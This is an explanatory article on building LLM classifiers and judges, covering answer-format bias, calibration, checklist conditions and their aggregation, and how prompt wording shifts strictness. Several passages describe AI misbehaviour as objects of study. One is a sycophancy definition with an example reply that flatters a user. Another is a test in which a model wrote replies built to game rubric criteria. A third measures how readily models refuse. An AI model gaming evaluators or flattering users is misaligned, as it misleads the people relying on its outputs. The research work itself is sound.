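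The models also judged 210 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal. Support was 74.5% with ratings and 60.7% with yes-or-no answers. It was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when those meanings were reversed. These statements have no correct answers, so the experiment shows that the format changes the models' judgments but not which format is right.

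### How a preference for "no" can coexist with over-affirmation

A preference for "no" can occur in the same answer as the over-affirmation described in the previous section, where models granted appealing properties too readily. Over-affirmation is an error in the model's judgement, while a preference for a word affects how the model reports that judgement.

Suppose that only 30 of the 100 borderline replies in the invented example are humble. With the ordinary question and "yes" listed first, the classifier labels 35 of the 100 humble, which is too many despite the format bias toward "no". Without that bias, it would label 50 humble. The format bias hides most of the over-affirmation, so removing only this bias would make the count less accurate.

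Reversing the question distinguishes over-generous judgement from a preference for answering "no". Over-generous judgement raises the number of items classified as humble under both wordings, while a preference for "no" lowers it under one and raises it under the other.

The evidence for the two effects also comes from different tasks. Models gave the inflated scores for profundity and empathy on scales from 1 to 5, where they couldn't answer "no". Yu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, found that models leaned towards negative answers in complex reasoning tasks, such as checking whether an answer is correct. These studies didn't compare ratings with yes-or-no answers from the same models on an appealing quality, so it isn't known how much a yes-or-no format would change the inflated scores.

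### The balance of yes and no among worked examples

Worked examples can also bias a model toward yes or no if most of them have the same answer, even when every example is correct.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that judged whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. The prompt included one of four sets of four worked examples: one set had three marked "no" and one "yes", two were evenly split, and one had three marked "yes" and one "no". The judge assessed the same 200 answers from each of two collections with every set. Two people labelled the answers independently, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

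When the examples were balanced or mostly "no", the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate. When the examples were mostly "yes", the judge's rate was 29.5 points above the human rate on one collection (86.0% against 56.5%) and 19.5 points above it on the other (83.0% against 63.5%). With the mostly "yes" examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers on the first collection and wrongly rejected 7.

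The evidence for this one-way pattern comes from one small judge, tested with one set of examples skewed toward "yes" and one skewed toward "no". The "yes" set also had a different mix of question types, although Ahmad and colleagues argue that this couldn't explain such a large jump. In a separate test with one example, acceptance was 5 to 7 points higher on average when the example was marked "yes". This result supports the direction of the effect, but the system that wrote the answers also saw the example, so its answers may have changed too.

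Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards accepting answers, so "yes" examples strengthened this tendency while "no" examples had to overcome it. Their results show little sign of it, since the judge accepted about as many answers as people did when the examples were balanced. They did not record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which would have tested the idea more directly.

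Balancing the examples takes almost no effort, but the judge's agreement with people was still only fair. The choice of examples also mattered. With a single example, the acceptance rate on one collection ranged from 53% to 71% across five choices of example, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four sets of examples. Each extra set requires another full run of the classifier.

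### What the remedies cost

Running every text with both orders of the answer options, "yes or no" and "no or yes", doubles the number of requests, and the researcher needs a rule for texts that get two different answers. Using each order for a random half of the texts avoids the extra requests and roughly balances the effect of order on the total, but each label still depends on the order used for that text. Neither method removes a model's preference for the word "no".

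**Reversed questions.** Asking the reversed question as well cancels a model's preference for a word, but it doubles the number of requests, and models handle negation badly. In Hasan and colleagues' tests, average accuracy was between 68% and 71% for the five ordinary ways of asking a question. It fell to between 49% and 58% for most of the reversed forms and to 29.2% for "Does it not follow that...?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17.5% with "not correct" or "not valid". People often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, and Sonnet's share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. "Does this reply lack humility?" is therefore safer than "Does this reply not show humility?", even if it is a less exact opposite.

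Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral letters requires no extra requests if the researcher swaps the letters' meanings from one text to the next. But the classifier has to keep track of what each letter means, and Huang found that some models favour particular labels. In Lu and colleagues' study, the K and L answers also differed from the ratings by 15 points, so neutral labels don't remove the effect of forcing a choice between two categories.

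**Graded ratings** avoid answer words such as "yes" and "no" and preserve information about borderline cases. In Huang's tests, reversing the scale or rewording the question changed the ratings of leading models little, but changed those of a small open-weight model much more. The researcher must still decide which scores count as humble, and ratings do not prevent over-affirmation, as the inflated empathy scores showed.

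The classifier can also answer in free text, which a second model then turns into a label. Huang tried this on the moral dilemmas, and 97.5% of 23,035 responses took a clear position. Labelling models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the responses and never assigned opposite positions. This method requires a second request per text and a rule for responses that don't take a clear position. It may also work less well for humility, since the dilemmas asked the model to choose between two definite actions.

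Letting a model reason before it answers often reduces format bias, though it makes answers longer and more expensive. Huang found that reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. But GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 with a little, and was still 0.11 with a lot.

Calibration adjusts the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" without changing the prompt. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) averages the log probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and to "no" over about 100 labelled texts, half of which have "yes" as the correct answer and half "no". It then subtracts these averages from the log probabilities for each new text and chooses the answer with the higher result. Suppose the averages are −1.4 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no", and a new text gets −1.0 and −0.5. The uncorrected answer is "no". After the subtraction, "yes" scores 0.4 and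 "no" scores 0, so the answer becomes "yes".

On average, the smaller Gemma and Llama models gained the most accuracy, but the gains varied widely. On a set of reading questions, calibration added 28.9 points to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B's 59.0% accuracy, but only 2.1 points to the instruction-trained version's 86.6%. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction to a different prompt or model, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases, and in about 22% when they changed the dataset. A researcher who rewrites the humility criterion would therefore have to calibrate again.

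Collecting labelled texts adds further work. If 5% of replies are humble, finding 50 for the calibration set means reading about 1,000 chosen at random. Corrections that need no labels take less work but are less dependable. In Bhatt and Ivanova's earlier study, a correction based on the model's preference for "yes" or "no" when given no question often created a bias in the opposite direction. Calibration also requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

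Unlike the wording changes, calibration on labelled texts can correct a bias toward yes or no whatever its source, including over-affirmation. But it mainly moves the threshold for answering yes. If it brought the original humility classifier's c from −0.45 to zero and left d′ at 2.59, the classifier would find 45 of the 50 humble replies and wrongly label 93 others as humble. Precision would rise from 20% to 33%, so two-thirds of the positive labels would still be wrong.

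## Necessary conditions and how their answers are combined

Calibration can make the humility classifier stricter, but it won't teach the classifier that a confident reply with a disclaimer at the end isn't humble. A criterion that lists what a humble reply must contain might do so. A feature is a necessary condition for a label if a text can't receive the label without it, and a sufficient condition if having it is enough. For example, being an animal is necessary but not sufficient for being a dog, while being a poodle is sufficient but not necessary.

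The narrow humility criterion sets three necessary conditions for a yes. The reply must give a claim, a specific way the claim could be wrong, and something to check. If any of these is missing, the classifier has a reason to answer no, which the broad question didn't provide.

Strictly, "yes only if" doesn't determine the answer for a reply that has all three features, such as the earlier arrogant reply about nitrogen. The classifier may still reject that reply by applying its own standard of humility. "Yes if and only if" makes the features jointly sufficient, so the classifier has to accept it.

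The features are also not necessary for humility itself, as the earlier gardening replies showed. They are necessary for the label only because the researcher defined it that way. The calculations below use that definition, so a reply counts as a true case if it has all three features.

### Three checks and a thousand replies

The researcher can turn each condition into a check, a yes-or-no question about that condition alone, and accept a reply only if all three answers are yes. Suppose each check gets a yes for 95% of the replies that meet its condition and for 20% of those that don't. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a mistake on one check makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. A reply that meets k of the three conditions then passes with probability

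0.95ᵏ × 0.20³⁻ᵏ

The table applies this to a new invented set of 1,000 replies. It includes 150 near misses, which meet every condition but one.

| Conditions met | Replies | Chance of passing | Expected number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 50 | 85.7% | 42.9 |
| Two (near misses) | 150 | 18.1% | 27.1 |
| None | 800 | 0.8% | 6.4 |

About 76 replies pass, and 43 of them are true cases, so precision is about 56%, up from 20% with the broad question. The checks miss seven of the 50 true cases, compared with two for the broad question.

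Much of this gain comes from a stricter threshold. The three checks together have a d′ of about 2.88 and a c of 0.37, compared with 2.59 and −0.45 for the broad question. Raising the broad question's c to 0.37 while keeping its d′ at 2.59 would bring precision to about 47%, and better discrimination accounts for the rest of the gain.

The gain also depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose that one reply in ten has a tone so pleasant that the classifier answers yes to every check, and that it gives correspondingly fewer mistaken yeses on the rest. Each check still gets a yes for 95% of met conditions and 20% of unmet ones. But 81 of the 800 replies that meet no condition now pass, instead of six, and precision falls to 28%. If the checks shared all their errors, precision would fall to 20%, the same as for a single check. Halo, described in the section on over-affirmation,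 could produce such errors. Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because the individual error rates are the same in every version of the example. The researcher has to look at how often the checks are wrong about the same reply.

Even with independent errors, near misses account for 27 of the 33 or so false finds. A reply that meets no condition becomes a false find only if the classifier mistakenly answers yes to all three questions, but a near miss needs only one mistaken yes, because yes is the correct answer to the other two. It is therefore useful to find out which condition the near misses usually fail. If 120 of the 150 near misses gave the reader nothing to check, and a clearer question reduced mistaken yeses on that condition from 20% to 5%, precision would rise from 56% to about 78%. Adding a fourth condition that the near misses already meet would exclude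 very few of them.

### Checks that demand too much

Every condition also gives the classifier another way to reject a good text. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* measures this effect in a task where the correct verdicts are known. An AI agent inspects a company's cloud systems and reports the security weaknesses it finds. The researchers invented 12 such systems and planted two weaknesses in each. In one, anyone on the internet could open a folder of payroll files, and the log that should have recorded who opened it was switched off.

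The judges, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, could see the full inventory of each system. For each system, they graded two correct reports and four flawed ones. The flawed reports missed a weakness, invented one, placed one on the wrong resource or exaggerated the consequences.

When the researchers asked only whether a report was correct, all three judges passed all 24 correct reports. Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a planted weakness, while Haiku passed 83.3% of them and Opus 75.0%. The instructions didn't specify how much an omission mattered, and the judges usually gave it no weight.

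The researchers then gave the judges checklists. One author wrote six checks per system, such as whether the report noted that the log was off. Opus wrote another set of 12 per system from the inventories alone. A report passed if it satisfied every check. The researchers also tried presenting the same checks as a single paragraph, and having the judge score each check from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The table shows the share of correct reports that Sonnet passed.

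| Checks | Yes-or-no list | One paragraph | Scores from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve generated | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

The hand-written and generated checks both caught every flawed report in all three formats, but the generated checks also rejected nearly every correct one. Most of these mistaken rejections came from requirements that weren't part of the agent's task, such as recommending that the company disable anonymous access. Changing the judge made little difference. With the yes-or-no lists, the three judges passed 95.8–100% of correct reports under the hand-written checks and 0–4.2% under the generated ones.

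The number of checks mattered less than what they required. Sonnet caught 52.1% of the flawed reports with two hand-written checks, 74.0% with four, and all of them with six. It passed 95.8% of the correct reports each time. Adding conditions that every correct report meets leads to almost no correct reports being rejected. With just four of the generated checks, only 20.8% of the correct reports passed.

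The judges differed when they rated reports from 1 to 5 on three general qualities and a report had to score 5 on each to pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With a pass mark of 5, the result depends on how readily a model gives full marks. A concrete yes-or-no question mostly avoids this problem.

These results have two limits. All three judges belong to one family of models, so judges from different companies might differ more. The hand-written checks also targeted the flaws that the researchers had planted, so their perfect catch rate is unsurprising. A list of specific conditions gives no grounds for rejecting a text with a fault that the list's author didn't foresee. In a larger version of the test set, 12 reports overlooked a real weakness outside the planted scenario, and the hand-written checks caught none of them. Sonnet caught all 12 with a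 different checklist, which included whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the inventory.

### Why ten good checks can make a bad test

None of the checks in a list has to be unreasonable for the whole list to be too strict. Suppose that ten checks each wrongly reject 5% of good outputs. Of 1,000 good outputs, 950 pass one check. If the errors are independent, a further check rejects 5% of those 950 and leaves about 902, and so on. The share that passes all ten is

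0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So the list of ten checks rejects about 40% of good outputs, even though each check on its own is right 95% of the time. For the list to pass 90% of good outputs, each check could wrongly reject only about 1% of them.

More good outputs pass here when the checks make the same errors, although shared errors lower precision in the humility example. If all ten checks wrongly rejected the same outputs, 95% of good outputs would pass, compared with only 50% if every check rejected different ones. The 60% figure lies between these limits.

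In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, the product of the individual pass rates was within two percentage points of the observed rate for 12 versions of the checklists. This is weaker evidence that the errors are independent than it seems, because one version for the system with the payroll files had three checks that each rejected every correct report. In that case, the product and the observed rate are both zero whether or not the errors are independent.

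Changing the aggregation rule, which turns the answers into one verdict, can let some good outputs pass that would otherwise fail. For another set of generated checks, averaging 7.7 per system, the researchers changed the rule from "all must pass" to "at most one no" and kept the judge's answers the same. The number of correct reports that passed rose from 2 of 36 to 25. Three rounds of rewording by a model had left it at 2.

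For the ten checks above, allowing one no would raise the share of good outputs that pass from 60% to 91%, but it would also let some flawed outputs pass. Suppose an output has a single flaw, which the relevant check always catches. It would never pass under the stricter rule, but it would pass 63% of the time if one no were allowed, because it would then fail only if at least one of the other nine checks wrongly rejected it.

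The reports on the payroll system show the same risk. In the larger test set, the hand-written checks caught five of the six flawed reports on this system, but four of those were caught by a single no, so a rule that allowed one no would have accepted those four. Such a rule makes sense when every check is somewhat unreliable and no single condition is essential, but it makes little sense when each check guards against a different serious fault.

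### The same test with human labels

The researchers repeated the experiment on two human-labelled collections. They took 146 conversation summaries from SummEdits, half of them consistent with the conversation. They also took 160 items from RAGTruth, which were answers and summaries based on supplied texts, half of them containing invented information. Opus wrote ten general checks for each collection, in order of importance, and Sonnet applied the first three, the first six or all ten. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two rates.

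| Collection and instructions | Good texts passed | Flawed texts caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits, no checklist | 91.1% | 76.0% | 2.05 |
| SummEdits, 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 1.85 |
| SummEdits, 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 1.69 |
| SummEdits, 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 1.71 |
| RAGTruth, no checklist | 80.6% | 88.1% | 2.04 |
| RAGTruth, 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 2.19 |
| RAGTruth, 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 1.92 |
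| RAGTruth, 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 1.42 |

Longer lists made the judge stricter on both collections but no better at separating good texts from flawed ones. Only the three-check list on RAGTruth separated them better than a free-form verdict did, and the improvement was small. A checklist therefore isn't necessarily better than a free-form verdict, even when every item sounds sensible.

One of the RAGTruth checks required an answer to draw no conclusions beyond what the source directly supports, and it rejected 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions. For example, one question was why Oracle has two chief executives. The passages said that its founder had stepped down and that two people would share the job. An answer that gave this as the reason failed the check, although the human annotators had accepted it. Avoiding all inference therefore isn't a necessary condition for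 a faithful answer, at least by the annotators' standard.

When Sonnet read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful texts instead of 41.2%. With the paragraph, it could treat a borderline inference as a minor fault. The format made almost no difference on the security reports, probably because it is clear when a recommendation is missing, however the judge reads the requirement.

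### Three conditions for sycophancy

Necessary conditions can also clarify a disputed concept. In the study of stored user notes, judges may have disagreed about sycophancy because they treated hedging differently. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a definition under which a reply is sycophantic only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- The user expresses or implies a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves. This is the cue.
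- The reply moves towards the cue, for example by agreeing, praising without grounds or building on a premise that it doesn't examine.
- The move makes the reply less sound in at least one of six ways, such as making it less accurate, making it more certain than the evidence allows or leaving out a correction that it needed.

In one example from the guidelines, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and says the introduction to a paper is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply agrees that the advisor is probably too cautious and advises against spending much time on revision, which meets all three conditions. Another praises the introduction's strengths but suggests checking whether it explains the problem clearly before submitting. It fails the last condition because it doesn't give up its own judgement to please the user. Under the guidelines, politeness, warmth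 and empathy also don't count on their own, so a judge can refuse the label to a reply that is merely kind.

The earlier multiplication doesn't apply here because each condition depends on the one before it. A reply can't move towards a cue that doesn't exist, and the loss of soundness has to result from that move. A judge that mistakes a neutral remark for a cue may then be more likely to see agreement with it. The last condition also joins six faults with "or", so each fault adds to the chance of a false positive, whereas each condition joined by "and" reduces it. If a judge wrongly found each fault in 5% of sound replies, and the errors were independent, it would find at least one fault in 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of them.

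Three people applied the definition to 48 constructed exchanges. Li and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly. It was 0.46 for the cue, 0.64 for the move towards it, 0.72 for the loss of soundness and 0.67 for the final label. The final label can be more consistent than one of its parts because two people who disagree about the cue still reach the same verdict if they both find the reply sound. A classifier might do better or worse than these three human annotators.

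Annotators could also mark a condition as indeterminate. If it was unclear whether there was a cue, the final label was "indeterminate", whatever the other answers were. But a reply that clearly fails one necessary condition can't be sycophantic, even if another condition is unclear. To minimize undecided cases, a researcher could classify any such reply as not sycophantic and use "indeterminate" only when a condition is unclear and none clearly fails.

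### Applying the rule outside the model

A classifier can answer every check correctly and still combine the answers wrongly. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) found this in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, where they used language models to select studies for literature reviews. The models read each paper's title and abstract along with the inclusion and exclusion criteria, then gave a single decision.

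Most reviews include a paper only if it meets all the inclusion criteria, but one review, about time pressure in software engineering, required a paper to meet only one of its two. The models sometimes rejected papers that met just one. When Mäntylä and colleagues asked about each criterion separately and combined the answers with a program, they found four relevant papers that the models had rejected for this reason. That is a substantial loss, since the human reviewers had kept about 15 of the 137 papers. Models also sometimes made the opposite mistake and treated "and" as "or".

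Gemini 2.5 Flash was particularly unreliable on an exclusion criterion that contained a negation, "The task studied is not a software development task." It often explained the paper correctly but then gave the wrong decision. A researcher can avoid this by asking whether the task is a software development task and reversing the answer in code.

Mäntylä and colleagues recommend asking about each criterion separately and combining the answers in code, although they haven't yet measured how much this improves screening overall. Because the program keeps the individual answers, the researcher can also see which condition a text failed and try a different rule without running the model again.

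It is less clear whether each check needs its own request. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, putting the same check in a shorter or longer list changed 2.1–3.5% of the answers, while repeating the same list changed up to 3.2%. The other checks in the list therefore had little effect on the answers to concrete questions about security reports. But separate requests reduced halo for most of the essay graders described earlier, so they may be worthwhile for qualities that are harder to tell apart.

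The choice between "and" and "or" also arises when a researcher combines several models' verdicts on one question. An "or" rule includes any paper that the most lenient model wrongly accepts, while an "and" rule excludes any that the strictest model wrongly rejects. Another of the reviews screened 445 papers for studies carried out in the software industry. When all three models had to agree, they selected 43 papers, and kappa with the human decisions was 0.77. Accepting every paper that either of two models selected would have given 228 papers and a kappa of 0.133. Most of the excess came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted almost any claim of relevance to industry.

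### Breaking up the answer or the standard

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which lead to one overall judgement, from atomic ones, in which every item is a minimal yes-or-no statement. The security checklists were atomic because they broke the standard into such items. A judge can also break up the text it is grading, by listing the claims in an answer and checking each one.

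Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared these approaches. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A candidate that left out part of the reference counted as only partly supported. Depending on its instructions, the judge broke up the candidate, the reference, both or neither. Each of three datasets supplied 200 questions and 400 answers. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy.

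| What the judge broke up | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | ASQA (ambiguous questions) | QAMPARI (questions with many answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 97.75% | 56.50% | 92.75% |
| Neither (holistic) | 96.75% | 72.00% | 99.75% |
| The reference | 97.25% | 93.25% | 99.50% |
| Both | 98.00% | 80.25% | 98.75% |

Splitting the answer into claims and checking each one worked badly on ASQA because half of the answers were incomplete. The claims in these incomplete answers were all true, so they passed despite the omissions. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 87% when it listed the claims in the reference and looked for each one in the answer. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, checking the answer's own claims worked at least as well as a holistic judgement for all four judges tested, and significantly better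 for two.

Unlike the holistic instructions, the original instructions for breaking up the answer didn't mention completeness, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. In a smaller test on 50 ASQA answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% with a version of those instructions that did mention completeness, and between 88% and 94% with three holistic versions. Still, Zhang's experiment didn't test checklists with an explicit aggregation rule, because the judge chose the final label itself. The requested output also put the verdict before the list of claims, so a judge that filled in the fields in order would have given its verdict before writing out the claims.

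The best method also depended on whether incomplete answers were accepted. Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. One gave the date on which the American states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but not the date on which Congress passed it. Under these looser labels, breaking up the answer came first for all three judges and breaking up the reference came last. First and last place differed by only three or four answers, and Zhang was the only annotator, so this ranking isn't reliable. But it shows how a method that finds every omission can do worse when omissions are acceptable.

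Like the reference in Zhang's experiment, the humility conditions list what has to be present. A classifier that judged whether each sentence in a reply sounded modest could easily miss that the reply gave the reader nothing to check.

### What makes a check usable

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a method for creating and testing rubrics, lists five properties that a criterion should have. Three language models vote on whether a criterion has each property. PReMISE scores replies from 0 to 10 on each criterion, but the properties apply equally well to yes-or-no checks. The examples in the table are invented.

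| Property | A humility check that lacks it | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| It measures one behaviour | Does the reply admit a specific doubt and stay friendly? | Does the reply admit a specific doubt? |
| Its conditions don't conflict | Does the reply commit to one answer and treat all answers as equally likely? | Does the reply commit to an answer? |
| The judge can see the evidence | Was the model really unsure? | Does the reply state what it is unsure about? |
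| The conditions are concrete | Is the doubt meaningful? | Does the reply name a fact that would make its answer wrong? |
| It is clear when the check applies | Does the reply say what to check? | If the reply gives advice, does it say what to check before following it? |

When all checks must pass, the instruction should specify how to answer a check that doesn't apply. In the last example, a reply that gives no advice could get a yes or a no. For the humility criterion, the answer should be no, since a reply must commit to a claim to qualify.

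A check can have all five properties and still be wrong. For example, "Does the report recommend disabling anonymous access?" is about one behaviour, and a judge can answer it from the text, but the agent's task didn't require recommendations. Similarly, in Roy and colleagues' own comparison of six methods of creating rubrics, a version of PReMISE produced the best-formed criteria, but another method's rubrics were best at predicting human preferences, and a third method's rubrics produced the most agreement between judges.

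Well-formed criteria can also be easy to exploit. Roy and colleagues had a model write replies designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent, much like the arrogant reply about nitrogen. A second model, which didn't know the scores, confirmed which replies violated the intent. At first, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers then revised the criteria, for instance by adding a clause about what not to reward or by capping the score when something essential was missing. The success rate fell to 36.0%, and agreement between judges barely changed (alpha fell from 0.531 to 0.519). For humility, a clause about what not to reward might exclude any reply that blames the user for possible errors.

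### Concepts without necessary conditions

Some concepts may have no feature that every instance shares. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was games. Many involve competition, luck, skill or amusement, but it is hard to find a defining feature that all games share. If humility is like this, any list of necessary conditions will exclude some humble replies.

A definition can require a certain number of features without making any of them essential. Suppose the researcher counts a reply as humble if it has at least two of the three features, so that the 150 former near misses are now true cases. With the same error rates as before, a rule that requires two yeses out of three finds 188 of the 200 humble replies. It also accepts 83 of the other 800, so its precision is 69%. But if the near misses aren't humble, the same rule has a precision of only 18%. The number of required features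 is therefore part of the definition, and the researcher shouldn't choose it just to get a plausible count.

Averaging scores across the features has a similar effect, because a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Averaging suits features that contribute to a quality by degrees, but not a necessary condition, whose absence should rule out the label whatever the other scores are.

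The researcher could also allow several routes to the same label. The widened humility criterion described earlier has three: the original conditions, an admission of not knowing, and the withdrawal of a claim. The researcher could also require that a reply on any route not claim certainty about something the model can't know. In code, the three routes are joined by "or", and the result is joined to this extra condition by "and". Applied correctly, the rule gives the researcher's preferred answer for all six gardening replies, including the arrogant one. That isn't evidence that the rule works, because it was designed around those replies.

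If no such rule seems right, the classifier can read the features together and give one overall verdict, as Sonnet did with the RAGTruth paragraph. It can then pass an otherwise good reply that has a small fault. But it must also decide how much each feature matters, which leaves unsettled part of the boundary that the criterion was meant to fix, and its verdict no longer shows which feature was missing. A reasonable compromise is to check the few essential conditions separately and make one overall judgement about the rest. The humility researcher might reject any reply that claims unwarranted certainty, then ask whether the remaining features together show that the reply takes seriously the possibility of being wrong.

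## How wording sets the strictness of a classifier

Adding conditions makes a classifier stricter, but so can a phrase that adds no condition. For example, the researcher could keep the broad humility question and add, "Answer yes only if humility is directly observable in the reply." This should raise the threshold, c, and might also change discrimination, d′.

### What an evidence phrase can do

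Suppose a classifier judges replies by their tone. If the phrase only makes it require a humbler tone, c will rise and d′ will stay the same. If the phrase instead makes it ignore tone and look for a sentence that admits a doubt, d′ may rise too, because friendly but overconfident replies will no longer pass.

However, "directly observable" wouldn't exclude every kind of false find, because it specifies where the evidence must be but not what counts as evidence. In "It needs nitrogen. I could be wrong, of course," the disclaimer is directly observable, so a classifier that follows the instruction could still accept the reply. It might also reject "You're right, I misread your photo," because the reply alone doesn't establish that the model had misread anything. If many replies were like these, d′ would fall.

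Other phrases lower the threshold, such as "Answer yes if there is any sign of humility." The phrase "if in doubt, answer yes" lowers it only for borderline cases.

### Clearer instructions and refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment on refusals is one of the few to measure both quantities while varying the wording. They treated a refusal as a yes and an unsafe request as a true case. Their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt named a priority, such as safety. An explicit one stated when the priority applied, for example by telling the model to decline if a request could enable physical harm. The third kind added a default for uncertain cases, such as refusing.

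| System prompt | Threshold for refusing (c) | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 |
| Explicit, with a default | 0.363 | 2.41 |

The models refused more readily as the prompts became clearer, but they didn't become reliably better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A model with these averages would refuse 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones under the vague prompt, compared with 80% and 5.8% under the prompt with a default.

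The prompt's emphasis had a larger effect than its clarity. The threshold averaged 0.302 for prompts that put refusing first and 0.553 for prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. One group of prompts told models to answer only when the evidence supported the answer, which resembles the humility researcher's phrase. These prompts had an average d′ of 2.25, compared with 2.46 for the prompts that put answering first, so asking for evidence did not improve discrimination here.

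Refusing a request is different from classifying it, though. A model can recognise a request as harmful and respond with a safe alternative, which this analysis counts as a failure to refuse. The explicit prompts told the models what to do about harm, but may have told them little about what harm is. A definition of humility could supply information that these prompts did not. The evidence is weakest for the three leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each on only 28 to 30 requests.

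### Telling the classifier the base rate

A doctor should want stronger evidence before diagnosing a rare disease, and a classifier could use a base rate in the same way. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text has a property, given the evidence, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. If the stated base rate rises from 20% to 80%, the odds beforehand rise from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16. An ideal judge would therefore add ln 16, or about 2.77, to its log-odds for every text.

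In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six small open language models (4 to 12 billion parameters each) to this ideal. The models classified German texts as written by a human or an AI. Laubrock told them in the prompt that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. He tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Raising the stated rate moved c in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both rates. Across all 72, c changed by an average of 1.19. Making the humility classifier stricter by that amount would cut its yes answers from 238 to about 56.

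The base rate mainly affected the threshold, c. The average change in d′ was only 0.14, with no consistent direction. Signal detection theory predicts no change in d′, however, and in 28 of the 72 comparisons the change was too large to attribute to sampling error alone. The order of the two answer options also mainly affected the threshold, moving c by 0.78 on average.

The models adjusted for the base rate, but by the wrong amount. Before post-training, their log-odds moved by 0.18 to 1.40, at most about half of the ideal 2.77. After post-training, five of the six moved by 3.67 to 10.93, which was too far. The increase was partly because post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. The shift also depended on wording. When the sentence gave the human share first instead of the AI share, the shift for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61, although both versions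 contained the same information.

Many of these models were also very poor at telling human texts from AI texts, with a d′ near zero or below. The post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.30 on newspaper texts, so it tended to judge the human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones. A better threshold can't correct this ordering.

If the humility researcher added "about 5% of these replies show humility" to the prompt, the classifier would probably become stricter. That could help if the researcher wants to find the humble replies and the 5% comes from a reliable earlier count. It is a bad idea if the researcher wants to measure how common humility is, because the researcher's guess would influence the result. If the researcher were comparing two chatbots and gave a different rate for each, the prompt could create a difference that isn't in the replies.

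### Longer prompts and the balance of errors

The amount of detail in a prompt can change a classifier's strictness even when its accuracy barely changes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models judged whether each of 600 answers to very difficult exam questions was correct, given the question and the verified solution. Each model used three prompts of different lengths at two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort.

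Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and the average difference between prompts was only 0.4 percentage points. The mix of errors changed much more. False positives, in which a judge accepted a wrong answer, made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Nine of the ten models became stricter as the prompts became more detailed.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call this share leniency. It divides the false positives by the judge's total errors, whereas a false positive rate divides them by the number of wrong answers the judge grades. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 errors on 600 answers. If 81.3% of those errors are false positives, it accepts 17 wrong answers and rejects 4 correct ones. If 52.4% are, it accepts 11 wrong answers and rejects 10 correct ones.

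If, for illustration, half of the 600 answers were wrong, the false positive rate would fall from 5.7% to 3.7%, much less than the drop in leniency suggests. In signal detection terms, c would rise from −0.32 to −0.02 and d′ would go from 3.80 to 3.62, which is roughly the pattern a pure change of threshold would produce.

Strict wording may not have caused the change. The longest prompts also had more worked examples and a step-by-step reasoning procedure, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of these from the effect of the detailed instructions. Examples alone can shift a judge's answers, as described in the section on answer formats.

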